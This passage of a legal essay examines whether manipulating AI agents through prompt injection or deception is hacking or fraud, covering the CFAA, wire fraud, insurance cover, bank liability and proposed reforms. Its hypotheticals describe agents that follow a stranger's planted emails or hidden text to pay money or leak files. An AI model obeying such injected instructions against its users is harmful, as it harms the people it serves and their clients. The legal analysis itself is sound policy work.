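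The rules deserve much less weight on whether an act is hacking, because they help security teams decide what to fix first and how to spend their budgets. OpenAI's requirement that an injection work half the time keeps its engineers from spending time on flukes, but a person who steals a file with a method that usually fails has still stolen it. Google's refusal to fix the invisible-text problem likewise shows only that Google did not think a fix was worthwhile. Companies also have an interest in the answer, because calling an attack "social engineering" can shift responsibility from their product to its users.

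Companies' practice is better evidence when competitors agree. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all distinguish someone who experiments in their own session from someone who turns another person's agent against that person. A court that follows Kerr in using social norms to define trespass could reasonably take that distinction into account. The companies' critical ratings may also matter when a court considers an operator's duty of care, since a business that deploys an agent would struggle to argue that injection was unforeseeable after Microsoft scored an example at 9.3.

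## Which label should the law use?

Whether exploiting a flaw in an AI agent counts as hacking or fraud affects how long the manipulator can go to prison, who can sue him and who bears the loss if nobody finds him. Legislatures and courts therefore have to decide, although a security team can fix the flaw without doing so.

### What the label changes

Suppose a furniture maker lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. A stranger emails the agent a false notice that one supplier has changed banks, and the agent sends the next payment, $50,000, to the stranger's account. No employee reads the notice. Fraud is the easier charge, because the stranger told a material lie to get money. To prove hacking, a prosecutor would have to show that the stranger entered the firm's payment system through its agent.

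| | Hacking under subsection (a)(4) of the CFAA | Wire fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prison term for a first offense | 5 years | 20 years |
| State of mind | He knew he lacked authorization and intended to defraud | He intended to defraud |
| Must he have accessed a computer? | Yes | No |
| Can the firm sue under the statute? | Yes, with at least $5,000 of qualifying loss | No |

Fraud carries a longer maximum sentence than hacking in both the US and England, although people tend to think of hacking as the more serious crime. In England, the basic hacking offense carries up to two years and fraud up to ten. The US maximums exaggerate the difference, since US sentencing guidelines base the recommended term for either crime largely on the amount lost.

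The hacking label matters more for people who didn't mean to cheat anyone. Subsection (a)(2)(C), which covers obtaining information, requires intentional access but no intent to defraud. A violation carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the person acted for financial gain. A broad definition of hacking could therefore criminalize someone who was only curious, while a broad definition of fraud would still require a dishonest purpose.

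A civil suit under the CFAA would help the furniture maker less than it might expect. The statute defines loss as the cost of responding to an offense, such as investigating it and restoring data, plus lost revenue and other costs caused by an interruption of service. The $50,000 may not count as loss, because the firm's systems kept running. The firm might therefore have to spend $5,000 on investigators before it could sue, which would rarely be worthwhile for a shop that lost $900.

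The wire fraud statute doesn't let victims sue. The firm could sue the stranger for deceit under state law, but it would have to show that its agent's reliance counted as its own. If prosecutors convict him under either statute, the court will normally order him to repay the money. Neither a lawsuit nor a repayment order will help the firm if he has disappeared.

### Computer fraud and social engineering in insurance

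The firm would then turn to its insurer. Insurers have long distinguished between losses caused by tampering with a computer and losses caused by tricking an employee. Many standard cyber policies exclude the second kind and leave it to crime insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026). Crime policies may exclude it too, unless the customer buys extra cover. That cover can require, for example, that employees confirm any change of bank details by a separate call or email.

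One precedent is the Eleventh Circuit's *Interactive Communications International, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Co* (2018). A company called InComm sold prepaid vouchers that customers could load onto debit cards by calling an automated system of eight computers. Callers found they could redeem one voucher repeatedly by making simultaneous calls. Over seven months they made 25,553 fraudulent redemptions with 1,988 vouchers, which cost InComm $11.4 million.

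InComm's policy covered losses "resulting directly from the use of any computer" to transfer money fraudulently. The trial judge ruled that the callers had used telephones, not a computer. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the callers had used the telephones to manipulate the computers and that it did not matter whether they knew a computer was answering.

InComm still lost, because the court read "directly" to mean immediately and without intervention. After each call, InComm sent money to a bank, a cardholder bought something and the bank paid the merchant. InComm could stop the money until that last step, and had once blocked $1.9 million.

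By this reasoning, the stranger probably used the furniture maker's computer when he emailed its agent. The loss is also more direct than InComm's if the agent sends the $50,000 to his account within seconds. An insurer might reply that the agent's decision came between the email and the payment, but the court did not count the telephone system's processing as an intervening step. The furniture maker's claim would be weaker if its agent queued payments for a clerk to release on Fridays.

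The wording of an insurance policy can matter more than how the crime was carried out. Simpson Thacher's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Crime Policy Covers Email Phishing Scheme* (2019) reports that the same court, again applying Georgia law, later found that a wire transfer induced by phishing did result directly from a "fraudulent instruction", which the policy in that case covered.

Some insurance policies cover both computer fraud and social engineering but treat them as mutually exclusive. In *SJ Computers, LLC v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2022), decided by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, the policy paid up to $1 million for computer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering. A thief had sent fake invoices to the company's purchasing manager, broken into the manager's email account and forwarded the invoices to the chief executive. The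 chief executive left the supplier a voicemail to check the new bank details, then wired $593,555 without waiting for a reply. The company first claimed for social engineering, then noticed the higher limit and changed its claim to computer fraud. The judge rejected the new claim because the email break-in had not by itself cost the company anything, and the company lost the money only when its chief executive believed the invoices.

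If the furniture maker had the same policy, it might be unable to collect under either the social engineering cover or the computer fraud cover. The policy defined social engineering as misleading "an Employee or Authorized Person", and an AI agent is probably neither. It defined computer fraud as an unauthorized and fraudulent entry of data directly into a computer system, which might describe the stranger's email. But another clause excluded computer fraud losses caused by fraudulent documents or instructions that the company used as the basis for sending its own instructions, and the agent used the false notice in this way.

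Cyber policies are no clearer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, based on what insurers say publicly. It treats as contested whether a prompt injection is "unauthorized access to a Computer System" under ordinary cyber policies. In Lowenstein Sandler's *Deepfakes and Insurance Policy Hot Takes* (2025), the lawyer Jeremy King calls prompt injection a new gray area because it happens without any unauthorized access. But the insurer Coalition lists the theft of customer data by prompt injection as a security failure that its policy covers, along with the exploitation of unpatched software. It lists tricking an employee into a wire transfer separately, as social engineering.

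Courts could reasonably read the same words differently in an insurance policy and in the CFAA, because they resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor and generally resolve doubts about a policy in the customer's favor. A judge could therefore hold that the stranger gained unauthorized access under the firm's policy but not under the CFAA. Insurers can also rewrite their policies at each renewal, so nobody needs to stretch the criminal law to get these losses insured. Even where a policy expressly covers AI, the limit may be low. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim.

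### When the bank has to pay

The furniture maker might also ask its bank for the money. Payment law classifies payments as authorized or unauthorized, which roughly correspond to deception and hacking. A payment is unauthorized if a thief makes it with a stolen password, but authorized if he deceives the account's owner into making it.

In the United States, the firm would probably bear the loss under either label. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that state law lets a bank and a business customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. The agent used the firm's real credentials, so the bank's checks would have found nothing wrong.

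American consumers have more protection. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), they typically bear at most $50 of an unauthorized credit-card payment and up to $500 of an unauthorized debit. But these rules may not cover a payment made by an AI agent. Goodwin writes that when a consumer gives an agent her credentials, the law presumes she authorized its transfers from her bank account, even those that go beyond what she intended. CBA, a trade group for American retail banks, says it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents' payments.

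A consumer whose agent made a bank transfer on a stranger's instructions could argue that the transfer was unauthorized. Federal rules treat a transfer as unauthorized if somebody else initiates it without authority, and she never gave the stranger her credentials. She should get her money back if the stranger initiated the transfer by using her agent as his tool, but she may not if the agent initiated it because he deceived it. Hacking law raises the same dispute over who accessed a computer, but here the hacking label would help a victim without sending anyone to prison.

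The label matters less to British consumers, because banks must normally refund unauthorized payments and must also reimburse many payments that criminals trick customers into making. The second rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities. Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026* says that reimbursement is capped at £85,000 a claim and that the sending and receiving firms each pay half. If the furniture maker were a British workshop with five employees, its loss would be well under the cap.

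But the reimbursement rule assumes that a criminal deceived a person into paying. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects that regulators will need to extend it to payments by agents manipulated through prompt injection or misleading product listings. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that picks a fraudulent merchant because someone manipulated the information it found online. People will not trust agents with money if users bear every such loss, but making providers bear every unexpected outcome may make the service too expensive to run.

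British regulators have acknowledged the problem but not settled it. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises payment firms, set out its plans in *Regulatory Priorities* (2026). Payment Expert (2026) reports that the authority will consider whether agents' payments require new rules. In July, the UK government asked in *Modernising payment services regulation* whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating for agents. The competition regulator has confirmed that existing consumer law covers transactions by AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

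In the United States, card networks have acted faster than lawmakers. Goodwin says Visa requires companies offering agent payments to verify what the user asked for, enforce the limits she set and keep records. These rules do not stop a user from suing the company when its agent exceeds her instructions.

### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump told federal prosecutors to prioritize some crimes involving AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the CFAA, the wire fraud statute and the identity fraud statute. It covers anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer, or who uses AI during illegal access to further another crime. One of its examples is "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" and then using the data for an unlawful purpose.

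The order targets criminals who use AI as a tool and doesn't mention tricking someone else's agent. A prosecutor could argue that the outsider in the hidden email case employed the worker's assistant to get her file. That reading is possible, but it assumes the access was illegal, which is the point in dispute. Wire fraud is on the list, but a customer who lies to a refund agent falls outside the priority unless he has also hacked something.

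The order does not settle which label applies, and it couldn't have created a new one. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* points out that the order establishes no new crimes.

### Too much and too little

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, written before companies gave language models control of their payments, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) worried that the CFAA might cover both too much and too little.

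They imagined the founder of a driverless-car company who defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant, so that the competitor's cars mistake them for speed limit signs and one crashes. They also imagined a shoplifter whose makeup leads a store's face-recognition system to take her for someone else. Both people mislead a camera, so a court that called the first hacking would find it hard to exclude the second. It might also have to treat a traveler who wears such makeup at an airport to protect their privacy as a hacker.

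They also cite *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found that pressing buttons in a certain order made a video poker machine declare him the winner. A federal court in Nevada refused to apply the CFAA because he had not bypassed any security measure. The customer who sends a refund agent a nonsense string is doing much the same thing.

If tricking a machine is not hacking, however, companies may have no clear duty to make their machines hard to trick. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, already brings cases against companies with poor security. Calo and colleagues suggest that the FTC could treat inadequate protection against known tricks as a separate unfair practice, without deciding that tricking a machine is hacking. They also want Congress to clarify the CFAA and exempt research.

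Separating the company's duty from the manipulator's crime is sensible, but an FTC case does nothing about the manipulator. The FTC's power over unfair practices also depends on harm to consumers, so it fits a case where an assistant leaks clients' files better than one where a refund agent gives away the shop's own money.

Deciding what to prohibit is easier for AI agents than it was for cameras. The privacy-minded traveler takes nothing from anyone, whereas the manipulators in the five test cases all obtain money or a file. A law could exclude the traveler by requiring that the person obtain something he has no right to.

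### Punishing only the worst cases

Kilovaty believes the CFAA already covers prompt injection, but he wants prosecutors to pursue only a limited set of harmful and dangerous cases. His main examples are people who get a model to write malicious code or sexual images of children.

A similar limit for agents that handle money might exclude the $900 refund and include the $50,000 payment. That would keep petty disputes out of federal court, but the size of the harm is a poor guide to whether someone has committed a crime. The hard bargainer does the same thing whether a careless shop's agent gives him $900 or $50,000. A thief who takes $900 from each of a hundred shops might escape if the law counted each shop's loss separately.

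The limit also gives people little warning if it depends on prosecutors' restraint. If prompt injection is a crime but the government prosecutes only serious cases, a user can't tell what he may safely type. The law would be fairer if it defined the crime by what the person does and let the amount of harm affect the sentence.

### Khanna's wider definition

Khanna would close the gap he finds in the CFAA by changing the definition of "exceeds authorized access" to include cases in which someone compels an authorized system to act outside "the scope of the user's sanctioned objectives". This fits the hidden email case well, since the worker wanted help with her mail and the assistant sent her file to a stranger.

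It works badly for the refund cases because the customer is the user, so an agent that pays him $900 has done what its user wanted. Congress could add the operator's objectives, but then the hard bargainer would be a hacker for persuading an agent to break a rule he might never have seen. The outcome would also depend on what "compels" means when a model can refuse a request four times and grant it the fifth time.

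Even if it is limited to users, the definition could cover ordinary business. Suppose a woman asks her agent to find the cheapest suitable kettle, and a shop's page persuades it to buy a better one for $10 more. Most people would call this advertising, but the agent has gone outside her objectives because of text that a stranger wrote to influence it. Tracebit's decoys, which make an intruder's agent stop working, could also meet the definition.

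A narrower amendment could cover the hidden email without these problems. Congress could say that a person accesses a computer if he knowingly causes someone else's agent to retrieve information he has no right to obtain. The kettle seller and the hard bargainer obtain no such information, and neither does a defender who only stops an intruder. The CFAA would still need an exception for good-faith testing.

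### A duty on the companies that deploy agents

Khanna also proposes that companies that deploy agents should owe a duty to take reasonable precautions against prompt injection and pay for losses if they don't. He wants stricter oversight of agents that can change data or carry out commands, especially in high-risk industries. The law firm Foley & Lardner says it isn't clear whether failing to test a model against such attacks would count as negligence, a defective product or something that requires a new law.

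Khanna's precedent is the FTC's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess, whose website was vulnerable to SQL injection. He reads it as placing the duty to prevent such attacks on developers. But the FTC had accused Guess of making false claims about the security of its customers' data, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it. The settlement is better evidence that companies must keep their promises about security than that they owe a general duty of care. The FTC has since treated poor security as a violation in its own right, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld its power to do so in a case against the hotel company Wyndham.

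The comparison also has a technical limit, because prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix. A duty to prevent every injection would amount to a ban on agents, so a reasonable standard would have to concern what an agent can do after someone has fooled it. A court could ask whether the operator took steps that are already possible: using ordinary software to cap payments, keeping the agent away from files it didn't need, and requiring confirmation before the agent sent anything to a stranger.

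The furniture maker already has a reason to be careful with its own $50,000, so a duty of care matters when other people suffer, such as a client whose medical history is in the worker's mailbox. Even then, negligence law in many American states gives little help to people whose only loss is financial, so a legislature might have to create the claim by statute.

The law can hold a careless operator liable and still find the stranger who committed the crime guilty, though some operators will object that they should not pay for someone else's crime. Courts already hold landlords and hotels liable in some cases when they ignore an obvious danger from criminals, and the criminal remains guilty too.

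### A computer-fraud offense for the United States

Many countries have an offense of gaining property by improperly influencing a computer, and Congress could create one too. It would help most in cases like the nonsense string, because prosecutors would not have to find an implied lie in meaningless characters or decide whether a system prompt is a gate.

For the other cases, Congress may not need to act. A lie told to an AI refund agent already fits the wire fraud statute fairly well. If courts began to require that a person be deceived, Congress could adopt the English rule that someone can make a false representation to a machine.

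The difficulty with a broader offense is defining "improperly", or its equivalents in other countries. The New South Wales test of authority raises the problem of the unseen $200 limit again. Germany's comparison with a human clerk protects people who bargain hard, but it can also excuse manipulation that no clerk would have fallen for.

Congress could combine the useful parts of these laws into one offense. It would apply to anyone who dishonestly obtains property by giving an automated system input that they know works by making the system malfunction. The offense would cover the nonsense string and text written to imitate the model's own reasoning. The statute would expressly exclude true statements, requests and bargaining.

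Some cases would still be hard because models sometimes accept absurd reasons, and a customer who offers one might be joking, bargaining or deliberately exploiting a defect. A jury could consider how he found the method and whether he kept using it after it worked. Someone who ran a program to search for characters that would make the model comply would have trouble claiming that he was only asking for a refund.

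### Notice, deterrence and operators' incentives

The fraud label gives people the fairest warning. Everyone knows that it is wrong to lie to get money, so a customer can tell that he shouldn't pose as the manager without knowing how the shop built its agent. A hacking charge based on a system prompt gives much worse warning, because the customer usually can't see the prompt and the shop can change it overnight. A hacking charge does give fair warning in the hidden email case, because nobody needs to see the assistant's instructions to know that a stranger's mailbox is off limits.

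These differences are reasons to use fraud law for lies told to get money, to use hacking law for taking information from other people's accounts, and to keep the new malfunction offense narrow. Prosecutors could still charge conduct that fits two of these descriptions under both laws, as they did with the help-desk calls.

Calling all manipulation of AI agents hacking would not increase the maximum sentence for someone who lies to get money. Criminologists have also generally found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A manipulator who uses an anonymous account to take $900 has little to fear from either label unless the police can trace him. Keeping records of what the agent received and where the money went would probably deter more people than adding five years to the maximum sentence.

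A broad criminal law might also make operators careless, because they could rely on prosecutors to police their agents. This risk is real but easy to overstate, because the furniture maker still loses its $50,000 when the stranger goes to prison, unless he can repay it. Rules about who bears the loss affect the company's behavior more directly. An insurer can require a software cap before it offers cover, much as some insurers already require a phone call before an employee changes a supplier's bank details.

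Consumers need different treatment because they can't redesign the agents they use. If a bank or an agent provider has to refund consumers whose agents are manipulated by strangers, it has a reason to build limits and confirmation steps that consumers could not build themselves. The refund should not depend on whether the stranger lied, typed nonsense or hid a bare command, because consumers can't prevent any of these.

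Under this approach, the hard bargainer would not be committing a crime, however much he gets. Some operators will find that difficult to accept if their agent gives an honest but stubborn customer $50,000. They may be able to recover the money as a mistaken payment, and they could have prevented the loss by setting a limit in the payment software.
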